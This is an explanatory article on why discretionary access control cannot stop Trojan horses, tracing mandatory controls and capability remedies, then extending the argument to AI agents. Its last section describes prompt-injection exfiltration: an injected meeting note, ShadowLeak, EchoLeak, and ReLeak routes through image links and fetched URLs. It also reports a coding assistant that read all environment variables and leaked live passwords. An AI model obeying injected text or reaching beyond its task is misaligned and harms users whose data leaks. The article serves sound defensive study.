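# The Trojan horse problem of discretionary access control and AI agents acting for users

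## Why file permissions cannot stop a user's own program from leaking data

Under discretionary access control (DAC), the file protection most computer users know, whoever controls a file decides which other people may read or change it, and the operating system enforces the decision. A Trojan horse is a useful program with a hidden function that exploits the permissions of whoever runs it. Even carefully set permissions do not reliably stop a Trojan horse, because a program normally runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. It can therefore copy that person's private files to someone else without breaking any access rule. Researchers working for the US military described the problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when people with different security clearances began to share the same machines. The problem matters again because of AI agents, which are programs built on language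 models that read a user's mail and documents and act through the user's accounts.

### Subjects, objects and the reference monitor

Security engineers divide a computer system into subjects and objects. An object is passive and holds information, such as a file, directory, printer or network interface. A subject is active and moves information between objects. The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (Department of Defense, 1985), the "Orange Book" that the department used to rate commercial systems, counts persons, processes and devices as subjects. Its official companion, *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems* (Jordan, 1987), leaves out persons and describes a subject as a process or device operating on behalf of a user. The second description is more useful here because a program always opens the file, even when a person is at the keyboard.

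An access matrix is a table of who may do what. It has a row for each user, a column for each object and, in each cell, the permitted operations, such as read, write or execute. Most cells are empty, so real systems store the matrix in pieces. Storing it by column gives each object an access control list (ACL) of which users may do what with it. Unix permission bits are a coarse version of an ACL, with entries only for the owner, one group and everybody else. Storing the matrix by row can give each user a set of capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both name an object and grant access to it. Jordan recommended ACLs, partly because an administrator can look at a file's list and see who has access. In a pure capability system, nobody can generally tell who has access to a given file, because holders can store capabilities and pass them along.

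Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, called the component that consults these lists the reference monitor. It checks every access by a subject to an object, including whether the access is of the right kind. Anderson set three requirements for a reference monitor. It must be tamper-proof, since nobody could certify a system whose monitor an attacker can alter. The system must always invoke it, even for the operating system's own programs. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test until they are satisfied that it is correct. The Department of Defense adopted all three requirements in 1985.

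The requirements cover how faithfully the monitor enforces the rules but don't specify the rules themselves. The Department of Defense defined DAC as a way to restrict access to objects "based on the identity of subjects and/or groups to which they ...". Under this definition, the controls are discretionary because anyone who holds a permission can pass it to anyone else, directly or indirectly, "unless restrained by mandatory access control". In mandatory access control (MAC), the system sets access rules from labels on users and data, and neither users nor their programs can change those rules.

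Jordan quoted this definition without its last clause. She also changed a word in her paraphrase, where the subject passes on *information* rather than *permission*, the word in the 1985 text. This small change matters because a user can keep every permission on a file to himself and its contents can still leak.

### The gift of a text editor

Anderson worried most about what he called the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to break through the system's controls. Most of the attacks in the first appendix to his second volume depend on mistakes in the operating system. In one, the system leaves other people's passwords in memory that the attacker's program can later read. In another, an interrupt during the error message for a failed login stops the system from counting the attempt, so the attacker can keep guessing.

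The Trojan horse, in the same list, works without any such mistake. The attacker offers a system's operators a program so useful that they adopt it, even though it may come from outside their control. Anderson's ideal "gift" was a text editor, because an editor has to open users' files to do its work. While a file is open, the editor may be able to copy all or part of it to another file that the attacker can reach. It can also record the user's identifier or password. In a footnote, Anderson credited the attack to D. J. Edwards, a researcher at the National Security Agency. Edwards also named it, according to the Charles Babbage Institute's summary of Edwards (2013), *Oral history interview with Daniel J. Edwards*.

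Anderson called the Trojan horse attack the quintessence of the malicious threat and wrote that it essentially bypasses whatever security controls most systems have. But he described it as an attack on the procedural controls around a system, meaning the human arrangements that decide which programs get installed. It could succeed only where those arrangements were lax, as he thought they were in too many places. This suggests that the remedy is to be stricter about what one installs. Anderson did not argue in that passage that permissions tied to identity must fail against such a program, no matter how well the system enforces them.

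Anderson required a running program to make only the references its user is authorised to make, and called it "immaterial" whether the user had written the program. This rule stops hostile users from gaining extra access by writing their own programs, but it lets a hostile program use all the access its user has. A reference monitor could meet all three of Anderson's requirements, follow this rule exactly and still approve every request a Trojan horse makes, because the user was entitled to make each one.

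The Department of Defense's 1985 description is more accurate than "bypasses": the hidden functions "surreptitiously exploit the legitimate authorizations of the invoking process".

### How Drake gets Doe's file

Jordan illustrated the attack with an honest user called Doe and a dishonest one called Drake. She credited a similar example to a 1985 article by Boebert, Kain and Young.

Doe keeps highly sensitive data in a file called DOESFILE and has set its ACL so that nobody else can read it. Drake has an ordinary account on the same system and no access to DOESFILE. Drake writes a utility program that does something useful, and buries in it a routine that reads DOESFILE and copies the contents into a file of Drake's own, DRAKESFILE. Drake sets the ACL of DRAKESFILE so that processes running for Doe may write to it and processes running for Drake may read it. The permissions that matter look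 like this:

| User | DOESFILE | DRAKESFILE |
|---|---|---|
| Doe | read | write |
| Drake | no access | read |

Drake then tells Doe how useful and efficient the utility is, and leaves out the rest. Doe runs it, and it appears to work perfectly. The checks go as follows:

1. The system starts the utility as a process with Doe's identity.
2. The process asks to read DOESFILE. The monitor finds Doe on that file's list with read permission and allows it.
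3. The process asks to write to DRAKESFILE. The monitor finds Doe on that file's list with write permission and allows it.
4. Later, a process of Drake's asks to read DRAKESFILE. The monitor finds Drake on the list with read permission and allows it.

Every access decision was correct. The only cell in the table that would have produced a refusal, Drake's access to DOESFILE, was never checked because none of Drake's processes requested that file.

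Doe had also made the access list on DOESFILE as strict as he could while keeping the file usable to himself. The permissive entry is on DRAKESFILE, a file Doe may not even know exists. Drake could add that entry because DAC lets each user set the permissions on his own files.

Records of the event would not help Doe much either. Jordan wanted systems to be able to log any attempt to access a protected object, with the time, subject, object and type of action. Such a log would show Doe reading Doe's own file and then writing to a file that Doe was allowed to write to. Jordan called for audit trails to detect hostile attacks on DAC, but also wanted the manuals for administrators and users to include an example of a Trojan horse that the audit would miss. Once the copy exists, changing the list on the original would not protect the copy. Jordan wrote of capabilities that taking away someone's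 access to a file does not take away the information in a copy.

### The argument in general form

Nothing here depends on the two users or their files. Write $R(u)$ for the set of objects that a user $u$ may read, and $W(u)$ for the set that $u$ may write. If permission depends only on identity, and a program carries its user's identity, then any program that $u$ runs can read everything in $R(u)$ and write to everything in $W(u)$. Now let $a$ be an attacker who has persuaded $u$ to run a program. The program can deliver any file in $R(u)$ to $a$ as long as

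$$W(u) \cap R(a) \neq \emptyset,$$

that is, as long as there is at least one object that the user can write and the attacker can read. The sensitive file's own ACL plays no part in this condition, beyond the fact that it lets the user in. Tightening that list, which is the obvious thing for a worried user to do, therefore leaves the leak exactly where it was.

The condition can also hold in stages. Suppose Doe cannot write to any file that Drake reads, but Doe can write to a file that Kim reads, and Kim can write to a file that Drake reads. If Kim also runs the utility, the data reach Drake in two steps.

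Besides copying data, a program can often change the permissions on the user's files. Jordan separated the right to read or write an object from what she called control permission, the right to decide who else may do so. In her account, DAC lets a user "or program operating on the user's behalf" set the access that others have. A Trojan horse that runs as the owner of DOESFILE may therefore be able to add Drake to that file's access list, so that Drake can read it directly and doesn't need a copy in DRAKESFILE.

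The damage a Trojan horse can do by changing access lists depends on who holds control permission. In the arrangement Jordan preferred, only a file's owner can change its list, so a program run by the owner can give others access to any of the owner's files. In a hierarchical arrangement, a department head may control the files of everyone below, and a Trojan horse run by the department head could open all of them. If one central administrator holds all control permissions, an ordinary user's program cannot change the lists, but it can still copy files the user can read. Copying is probably better for an attacker anyway, because an altered list stays on the file, where the owner might notice it.

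### What the argument assumes

The attack needs a program that inherits its user's authority, a place that the user can write to and the attacker can read from, and a user who runs code that nobody has properly checked. Removing any one of these stops the attack as described, but each is harder to remove than it looks.

Systems don't have to give a program all of its user's authority; Jordan wrote only that this happens "on most systems". If the system gave Drake's utility access only to the objects it needed for its advertised task, it would refuse the hidden routine's request for DOESFILE, provided Doe was using the utility on something else. Anderson's text editor is harder to restrict this way. Doe can't edit DOESFILE unless the editor has access to it, so even the narrowest possible grant includes the file the attacker wants. The system would also have to control where the editor may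 write.

To leak the file, the editor needs somewhere to copy it that Doe can write to and Drake can read. DAC makes it almost impossible to rule out such a place. Drake can create a file at any time and add Doe to its access list, and the program, running as Doe, can often create a file and add Drake. Closing this route requires a rule that neither user can change. Mandatory controls provide such rules, including the \*-property ("star property"), which stops a program from writing information to a lower security level than the information it can read.

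The remaining premise, which Anderson's explanation pointed to, is that Doe runs unvetted code. If competent and honest people had examined every program Doe runs, inherited authority would do no harm. Jordan thought that testing and trusted distribution should keep Trojan horses out of software from the system's manufacturer. Programs from other sources lack that assurance, and where the threat is very high, she advised assuming that unevaluated software contains Trojan horses.

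Hidden code can reach users even through the manufacturer's own distribution channel. Karger and Schell's *Thirty Years Later* (2002) revisits their 1974 security evaluation of Multics, which they considered the most secure operating system then available in the industry. To test whether hidden code would survive quality assurance and reach customers, they planted a trap door, a concealed way around the protection, in the development system at MIT. It was harmless, but one more instruction would have made it malicious. Honeywell, the manufacturer, delivered it to an Air Force computer centre in the Pentagon. Although the published evaluation briefly hinted at the trap door, nobody found it until about a year later, when an audit at a General Motors site ran into an odd error.

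A Trojan horse in a utility has to get past the same kind of inspection as a trap door in an operating system, and utilities usually get less of it. Karger and Schell had predicted that professional attackers would come to prefer malicious software to other methods, and by 2002 they described it as very common on the internet. It seems safer to assume that unvetted code will run, and to limit what it can reach and where it can send data.

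### What discretionary control is good for

Jordan still saw uses for DAC. It keeps honest users from browsing through each other's files, prevents accidental disclosure and destruction, and lets people share data when they want to. The Department of Defense similarly expected users of C1 systems, the lowest class it rated as offering discretionary protection, to be cooperating with each other and working on data of the same sensitivity.

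Jordan wrote that DAC "cannot deter hostile attempts to access sensitive information", and that an elaborate version of it may give "illusory security" to people who have never heard of Trojan horses. That warning applies as much to ACLs, the mechanism she recommended, as to any other. ACLs let Doe specify exactly which people may read DOESFILE, but Doe's real exposure is to the programs Doe runs. Stopping a determined attacker requires something other than the user's discretion, such as mandatory access control, Jordan's example.

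## How mandatory controls and narrower permissions limit a Trojan horse

Under mandatory access control (MAC), Drake can no longer receive the stolen copy just by setting permissions on his own file, because the system also compares labels that he can't change. The most influential set of mandatory rules is the Bell–LaPadula model, which two researchers at the Mitre Corporation developed for the US Air Force from 1973. It stops programs from copying data to a lower label, but doesn't prevent theft between people who share a label. In the 1980s several researchers tried to prevent such theft by limiting what each program could open.

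### Levels, dominance and the two rules

A security level combines a classification, such as Secret or Top Secret, with a set of categories for the subjects a person needs to know about. One level dominates another if its classification is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. With $c$ for the classification and $K$ for the set of categories,

$$(c_1, K_1) \geq (c_2, K_2) \iff c_1 \geq c_2 \text{ and } K_1 \supseteq K_2.$$

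Some security levels cannot be ranked against each other. For example, Top Secret with a naval category does not dominate Secret with a nuclear category, because being cleared for naval files is not a reason to read nuclear ones.

*The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restates the model in simpler notation, with two basic kinds of access. Observing an object takes information out of it, and altering an object puts information in. Under the simple security condition, a subject may observe an object only if the subject's clearance dominates the object's level. This resembles the rule for paper documents, and it would stop Drake from opening DOESFILE, though Drake never tried to open it.

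The \*-property covers copying. If an untrusted subject can observe $o_1$ and alter $o_2$ at the same time, then

$$\text{level}(o_2) \geq \text{level}(o_1).$$

A system can enforce this by giving each running subject a current level no higher than its user's clearance. An untrusted subject may observe only objects whose level its current level dominates, and alter only objects whose level dominates its current level. Dominance is transitive, so the level of any object the subject alters also dominates the level of any object it observes, as the condition on pairs of objects requires. The monitor also does less work, because it checks each request against one level instead of against every file the program has open.

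The first report on the model, Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), does not include the \*-property. In this report, the first of three volumes that year, they defined security by clearance and need-to-know alone. Near the end, they warned that a subject with "append" access to a file might add material more highly classified than the file, where someone with a lower clearance could read it. Rushby found the \*-property in Volume II, dated May 1973, and the version with current levels in Volume III, dated December.

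### Why a chain of copies cannot move data down

Suppose a secret starts in one object at level $L$ and no object's level changes. The claim is that every object that ever holds any part of the secret has a level that dominates $L$.

Every object that holds part of the secret has a level of at least $L$, the level of the original. This is true at the start, because only the original holds the secret. Suppose it is still true after $n$ transfers, and an untrusted subject then carries part of the secret from object $p$ to object $q$. The subject must observe $p$ and alter $q$, so $\text{level}(q) \geq \text{level}(p)$. Since $p$ already held part of the secret, $\text{level}(p) \geq L$. Therefore $\text{level}(q) \geq L$, and the claim is true after $n+1$ transfers, however many people run the utility or intermediate files it uses. By the simple security condition, anyone who can read a copy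 has a clearance high enough for the original.

The proof also assumes, as Rushby made explicit, that whatever a subject writes can depend only on objects it can observe at that moment. If this assumption fails, a program could read a secret file, close it, remember the contents and later write them at a lower level. The system therefore has to control a program's working memory as well as its files.

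Jordan reran the attack on Doe with two levels, sensitive and non-sensitive. Doe and DOESFILE are sensitive, while Drake and DRAKESFILE are non-sensitive. The utility runs with Doe's identity and level, reads DOESFILE as before, and then tries to write to DRAKESFILE. That file's access list still permits Doe to write, but the monitor blocks the write because a program running at the sensitive level may not write to a non-sensitive file.

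Changing the labels would not make the attack work. If DRAKESFILE were sensitive, the utility could write to it but Drake could not read it. If Doe ran the utility at the non-sensitive level, it could write to DRAKESFILE but could not read DOESFILE. Doe may still be able to write to many files that Drake can read, but the utility can't write to any of them while it can read DOESFILE.

The Department of Defense wrote in 1985 that the \*-property "is sufficient to prevent the compromise of information by Trojan Horse attacks". Its criteria required mandatory controls only in the four highest classes, B1, B2, B3 and A1. A system rated C2 had individual logins and an audit log but needed no labels, so the original attack would have worked on it.

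### What the \*-property leaves open

"Compromise" here means disclosure. The \*-property allows a program to write to higher levels, so a non-sensitive program may add rubbish to a sensitive file if the file's access list permits it. A Trojan horse running at Doe's own level can also delete or falsify Doe's files. Biba's integrity model uses labels to keep less trustworthy data out of more trustworthy objects. Nagle (1988), in *Trojan horses in mail text*, considered it a possible "holding action" but too restrictive for most users. He worried about mail whose text makes an editor "do interesting things" and expected mail to affect "intelligent agents" in the same way. He thought the Orange Book did not help with this.

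Disclosure can also happen through covert channels, which are ways for one process to signal to another in violation of the security policy. A storage channel uses some stored value that one process can affect and another can read. A timing channel uses changes in how quickly the system responds. Rushby described a storage channel that Millen and Cerniglia credited to P. S. Tasker of Mitre, and it obeys both of the model's rules:

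1. A Trojan horse running at a high level reads a secret file.
2. It encodes the secret in its choice of low-level files to open for reading, for example by opening a file for a 1 and leaving it closed for a 0.
3. It closes the secret file and lowers its own current level.
4. It checks which of the low-level files it has open, reconstructs the secret and writes it to a low-level file.

The secret has moved to a lower level even though no program observed a high file and altered a low one at the same time. The inductive proof does not cover this leak because the message passed through the list of open files, which the model does not treat as an object with a level.

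The Department of Defense did not expect manufacturers to remove every covert channel, since doing so could slow the system for legitimate users. It considered a system with a channel faster than 100 bits per second too exposed to be called "secure", because many terminals ran at about that rate. It accepted channels below one bit per second in most settings, but wanted systems, where possible, to be able to audit any that might exceed one bit every ten seconds. At one bit per second, with eight bits to a character, a Trojan horse could send an eight-character password in about a minute and a thousand-character memo in a little over two hours. The department's criteria addressed covert channels only for class B2 and above.

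Trusted subjects are another way around the \*-property, because the model exempts them from it. Real systems need such exceptions, if only to declassify a document, but a Trojan horse inside an exempt program could write secrets anywhere. An exempt program that contains no Trojan horse can also leak them. Rushby repeated an example from T. Taylor in which a trusted program copies one file to another at the same level. While it runs, an attacker raises the level of the source file and puts more highly classified material into it. The program then copies this material into the lower-level destination file.

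### The dispute over System Z

Bell and LaPadula had also proved a "Basic Security Theorem". Roughly, if a system starts in a secure state and no change introduces or keeps an access that breaks the rules, every later state is secure. Some people took the theorem as a reason to trust the model. McLean's 1985 paper *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* proved the same theorem for a model with the \*-property reversed, so that programs could copy secret files into unclassified ones. The proof uses induction over the states of a system, and would also work for almost any other definition of a secure state.

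McLean, who worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, then gave a more damaging example in *Reasoning About Security Models*. The hypothetical System Z responds to any request for access by downgrading every subject and object to the lowest level and granting the request. Because all levels are now equal, the new state satisfies both of the model's rules, yet everyone can access everything. McLean concluded that a definition of security must restrict the changes a system can make as well as the states it can be in.

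Bell replied in 1988, in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, that the model was meant to capture only some parts of what people mean by security. A designer who did not want System Z's rule could forbid it by adding tranquility, the principle that objects keep their levels. He also described a system that might need the rule. Forward observers would carry it on their backs, and when they were about to be captured, it would overwrite every file and then mark the empty files unclassified.

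McLean had already considered tranquility as an answer. He pointed out that the model's later, fuller statement did not include it and even had a rule for changing an object's level. He was right about the definition. This matters for Trojan horses because the proof that copies can't move down assumes that levels stay fixed, so without some limit on level changes the \*-property is not "sufficient" even against ordinary copying. Bell was right that a designer can add what is missing. The Department of Defense did so in its criteria, which required a system to prevent arbitrary changes to labels and allow downgrading only with authorisation.

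### Theft between users with the same label

Suppose Drake also has clearance for sensitive data. He labels DRAKESFILE sensitive, leaves its access list unchanged, and waits for Doe to run the utility. The monitor allows the copy because both files have the same level. Drake can then read the copy, although Doe never gave him permission to read DOESFILE.

Narrower categories would separate some of these users, but anyone who shares a level with Doe could still attack him this way. The Department of Defense suggested that systems support at least 64 categories, but 64 would be too few to give every user at a large site a private one. *Limiting the Damage Potential of Discretionary Trojan Horses* (Karger, 1987) addresses the remaining risk from users at the same level. Karger revised the paper as a chapter of his Cambridge thesis, *Improving security and performance for capability systems*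 (1988), where he also reviewed other attempts to solve the problem.

One of the earliest came from Case Western Reserve University. Under its rule, a process may copy information from an object $r$ to an object $r'$ only if everyone who may read the copy may also read the original:

$$\text{readers}(r') \subseteq \text{readers}(r).$$

This is the \*-property with lists of readers in place of security levels, and the same induction shows that no chain of copies can reach a new reader while the lists stay fixed. The scheme would stop Drake, who may read DRAKESFILE but not DOESFILE. But the Case Western researchers found it "much too rigid to be of any use", except perhaps in a small environment. Even adding one user to an object's list proved too complex, because before Kim can read a report, someone has to check that she may read every file that contributed to it.

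Boebert and Ferguson proposed a less demanding check in 1985. In their design, every request for a file must pass through a trusted dynamic linker between programs and the file system. The linker compares the user who ran the program, the person the program came from and the owner of the file. If Doe runs Drake's utility and it tries to tamper with Doe's files, the names don't match and the linker raises an alarm. Karger objected that people borrow programs to use them on their own files. A borrowed compiler has to read its user's source code and write a compiled version, and a check based only on people's names can't distinguish this from an attack.

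### Karger's FORTRAN compiler

Capability systems seemed to offer a better answer because a user could start a suspect program with capabilities for only the files it needed. Karger explained that this did not happen in practice because people refer to files by name, so a capability system needs a directory manager that takes a name and returns a capability. Most text editors let users type file names while the editor is running, so the editor needs access to the user's directory. A Trojan horse in the editor can then request any file in that directory by name. The editor on CAP-I, an operating system for Cambridge's capability computer, was vulnerable in this way. Karger blamed the way people used capabilities more than capabilities themselves, because using them properly took a discipline that most programmers and users would not accept.

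He proposed a trusted name-checking subsystem between programs and the directory manager. It knows what the user typed, and it has tables describing the files that each command normally uses. In his example, a user asks the FORTRAN compiler to compile a program called XYZ, and the compiler contains a Trojan horse. The subsystem treats its requests as follows:

| Compiler's request | Normal for this command? | Response |
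|---|---|---|
| Read XYZ.FOR, the source code | yes | allow |
| Create XYZ.OBJ, the compiled code | yes | allow |
| Create XYZ.LIS, the listing | yes | allow |
| Write to LOGIN.COM | no | ask the user |

LOGIN.COM contains commands that the system runs when the user logs in, so a Trojan horse in a compiler can change the file to run more code later. An access list would allow the change because the user is allowed to edit the file. The name-checking subsystem detects that a compiler doesn't normally change LOGIN.COM.

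Karger preferred that the subsystem ask the user about an unusual request rather than refuse it automatically, since the request may be legitimate. The question and answer must travel over a trusted path, a connection to the user that other programs can't imitate, or the Trojan horse could answer for the user. New entries in the tables need the same protection. A text editor may open almost any file, so Karger suggested that the subsystem itself ask for the file name. By typing the name, the user also gives permission, so no second question is needed.

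This works less well when nobody is at the terminal. One command to build a large piece of software may use thousands of files over many hours. Karger mainly proposed compiling such a batch job in advance. A trusted program would work out which files each step needed, ask the user about any that looked odd, and store the approved plan where untrusted code could not change it. But the user could have to approve hundreds of names, and Karger expected a bored user to miss the one attack among them. He also reported two suggestions that nobody had yet studied in depth. Kahn suggested letting users approve whole patterns of file names before a job starts, and Lomas suggested letting the job write to new versions of files, which would stay inaccessible until the user approved them.

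Karger warned that even when asked only a single question, users might always answer "yes" regardless of its content. The only remedies he could offer were frequent training and an audit of their answers. This is a serious weakness because the tables leave unusual cases to the user, and mistakes in those cases do the most harm.

Karger also admitted that a Trojan horse could hide sensitive data in its legitimate output. The compiler could encode part of the user's source code in XYZ.OBJ, and if the user later gave the compiled program to Drake, Drake could extract it. The subsystem would not block this attack, because it uses only expected file names. Karger therefore thought his method was better at preventing unauthorised changes than leaks, although it could not stop a compiler from putting faulty code in its legitimate output file. He thought the method could work only because people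 use computers in "extremely stylized ways".

### What Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved

Karger found the hidden-output problem unsurprising given *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976), which he described as proving that the confinement problem is undecidable for general access matrices. The confinement problem is how to stop a program from passing on its user's data. The paper's theorem, however, is about access rights rather than data.

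Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman modelled a protection system as an access matrix with a fixed, finite set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present, and may then add or remove rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects. Given a starting matrix and a right such as "read", they asked whether any sequence of commands could add that right to a cell that did not already contain it. They proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every such system. Commands can be written to simulate any computer program and add the right only when it halts, so such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem.

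In Drake's original attack, no right leaks. Drake never gains permission to read DOESFILE, and the matrix does not change. While the matrix stays fixed, a simple graph shows whether data could reach him through ordinary copying. The graph has an arrow from one file to another whenever some user can read the first and write the second, and data can reach Drake if a path leads from DOESFILE to any file he can read. Once users can create files and change access lists, the answer also depends on which rights can leak, since each new right may open another path. But the theorem does not explain Karger's difficulty with the compiler, because a subsystem that checks only file names cannot detect a hidden message in XYZ.OBJ even if nobody's rights ever change.

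## How prompt injection gives AI agents a similar weakness, and where the comparison fails

An AI agent can leak Doe's files much as Drake's utility did. Drake no longer has to write a program, only to put text where the agent will read it. This attack is called prompt injection, and it works when the AI model follows the text as if it were an instruction from its user. Access checks don't stop it because the agent, like the utility, acts with the user's authority. But the agent's own code may contain nothing malicious, which weakens some of the older remedies.

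### How an agent gets its authority and its instructions

A language model only produces text. When that text includes a request for an action, such as opening a file or sending an email, the software around the model, called the harness, carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model's output contains no more requests.

The agent takes these actions with the user's authority. A coding agent on Doe's computer usually runs as a process with Doe's identity, so it can open anything he can. An agent that works with online services holds access tokens, which Doe's mail or storage provider issues when he connects his account. The provider treats any request that carries the token as a request from Doe. A token can grant less access than a full login, such as permission to read mail but not send it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices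 for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, also describes a "logged out" mode in which the agent has none of the user's credentials, but an agent in that mode couldn't sort out Doe's mail.

An AI agent's harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any opened documents into one stream of text, and the model predicts what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop that attack by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no separate input for commands. Developers can mark where a document begins and ends, but the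 model has only a learned tendency to respect the marks.

### An attack through meeting notes

Suppose Doe asks his agent to summarise the notes of a meeting and email the summary to Bob. Drake is a stranger from another company who has no access to Doe's files but can edit the shared notes. He adds a line asking for Doe's salary file to be sent to his own address. If the model follows it, the agent makes these calls:

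| Tool call | Who wanted it | May Doe do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the meeting notes | Doe | yes |
| Read the salary file | Drake | yes |
| Email the salary file to Drake | Drake | yes |
| Email the summary to Bob | Doe | yes |

The storage and mail services check only the last column. Doe may read his own salary file and email anyone whose address he has. No service checks whether Drake may read the file, because Drake never asks for it. Bob gets his summary, so the agent appears to have worked correctly.

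Each premise of the classic attack has a counterpart in prompt injection. The agent inherits authority through its access tokens. Email is the place that Doe can write to and Drake can read from. In 1987 Drake needed an account on Doe's system and a file there with the right access list, whereas now he needs only his ordinary inbox. Unchecked text takes the place of unchecked code, although the text does nothing until a model treats it as an instruction.

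### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, arrived at nearly the same conditions. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In the notation used earlier for what someone can read and write, with $g$ for the agent, $a$ for the attacker and $s$ for a secret, the conditions are

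$$s \in R(g), \qquad W(a) \cap R(g) \neq \emptyset, \qquad W(g) \cap R(a) \neq \emptyset.$$

Prompt injection can leak a secret when the agent can read the secret, the attacker can write something the agent reads, and the agent can write something the attacker reads. The second condition replaces the Trojan horse attack's requirement that Drake persuade Doe to run his program.

Willison's version describes the agent's tools, which may have less access than the user does, so Doe can remove a condition without giving up any of his own access. The Frontier Model Forum suggests letting an email agent process only messages from trusted senders, narrowing its access to the inbox, or allowing it to send only to approved recipients. Each restriction also makes the agent less useful. For example, an agent that ignores unknown senders will miss messages from new customers.

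More tools can send data out than it may seem. Even fetching a web page can do so, because the agent chooses the address, the address can contain stolen data, and whoever runs the server sees it. In Bell–LaPadula terms, fetching the page both observes and alters. Willison counted loading an image, and even showing the user a link to click, as ways to send data out.

The conditions don't have to hold at the same time, either. The Frontier Model Forum warns that injected text can enter an agent's saved memory and reappear later. An agent might read a stranger's document on Monday, when it has no access to private files, and open the private files on Tuesday with the stranger's instruction still in memory. The Bell–LaPadula rules needed a similar precaution about what a program retains in memory after it closes a file.

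Like the \*-property, the trifecta concerns disclosure. An injected agent with no way to send anything out may still be able to delete Doe's files.

### A leak from ChatGPT's research agent

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a leak that the security company demonstrated in 2025 against Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that gathers material and writes a report. The user had connected it to Gmail and asked it to research the day's emails about a new employee process. The inbox contained a genuine HR message and an email from the attacker. Deep Research read both and sent an employee's name and address from the HR message to a server the attacker controlled.

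The user did not have to open the attacker's email and saw no sign of the leak. The data left from OpenAI's computers, so monitoring on the user's device or the employer's network could not have caught it. Radware reported the problem on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged the problem and marked it resolved on 3 September.

Vendors had promptly fixed almost all the earlier leaks that Willison collected, usually by closing the route the data took out. The Frontier Model Forum describes one such measure, which stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not already publicly indexed. This would block an address invented to carry somebody's personal details. This kind of fix removes one object from $W(g) \cap R(a)$, but the model may still follow the injected text, and the attacker can look for another route.

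Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to work emails, chats and files, has been vulnerable to prompt injection more than once. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, studied a 2025 flaw that let an attacker extract data with a single email. About a year later, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more ways to extract data. These sent the data out through an image address, a link to a saved file or code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft patched all three between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and the researchers knew of no attacks outside their own work.

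### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

A Trojan horse is hostile from the start, while Doe's agent may contain no hostile code. An older failure is a closer match in that respect. Norman Hardy came across it around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept a statistics file in its own directory, recording which language features people used. To allow this, the staff had given the compiler, whoever was running it, permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records.

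Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, an honest program led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. The compiler had one authority from the user and another from Tymshare, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. The staff added a system call for selecting one, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging file instead of typing a file name. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct output to it.

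Hardy described Trojan horses as the "companion problem" in systems based on access lists, because a user who runs a program hands over authority in the same way. An injected agent partly resembles both the Trojan horse and the compiler. Like a Trojan horse, it misuses the authority of the user who runs it, but like the compiler, it is an honest program that an outsider misdirects. David C prefers to call language models "inherently confusable" deputies, since he doubts that anyone can fully cure the confusion. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps Hardy's term "confused deputy" for agents misled by messages from other agents, and lists injection through documents separately. The term seems to fit the mechanism in both cases. This matters in practice because a search for hidden functions would find nothing wrong with an honest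 deputy.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies Hardy's remedy to agents. The agent writes a program that can open a file only through an unforgeable value that stands for a directory. If the program gives a file name as ordinary text, the system rejects the program before running it. If Doe gave his agent access only to the folder of meeting notes, it could not open the salary file, whatever Drake wrote. But if Doe saves time by giving it access to his whole home directory, it can open the salary file too, a problem Karger had also found with text editors.

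David C also relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. After reading notes that Drake can edit, the agent could do only what Drake may do. It would lose access to the salary file, but it also couldn't email Bob from Doe's account, which was half of what Doe asked for.

### Where the older remedies fit badly

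Stricter vetting of software before installation, which Anderson's account pointed to, would not protect Doe here. His agent could pass a perfect inspection and still receive a harmful instruction in a document a month later. For vetting to give the same protection, someone would have to check every email and web page before the agent read it. Software can do some of this checking, but EchoLeak evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions.

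Karger's remedy relied on programs being as predictable as a FORTRAN compiler. But an agent asked to "sort out my trip to Lisbon" might reasonably open a calendar, old emails and a scan of a passport. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum the user's task requires, and admit that this minimum is often unknown in advance. The actions needed for Doe's request are easier to predict because it names one document and one recipient. CaMeL, a 2025 defence, uses this predictability by planning from the user's request alone.

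The classic argument's condition for a leak applies unchanged to AI agents. It depends on what a program can read and write, not on anyone's motive, so it also covers an agent that oversteps without an attacker. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) reported on a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all the computer's variables instead, and leaked live passwords. Ji and colleagues leave out such cases because they assume that agents exceed their privileges only when hostile input prompts them to.

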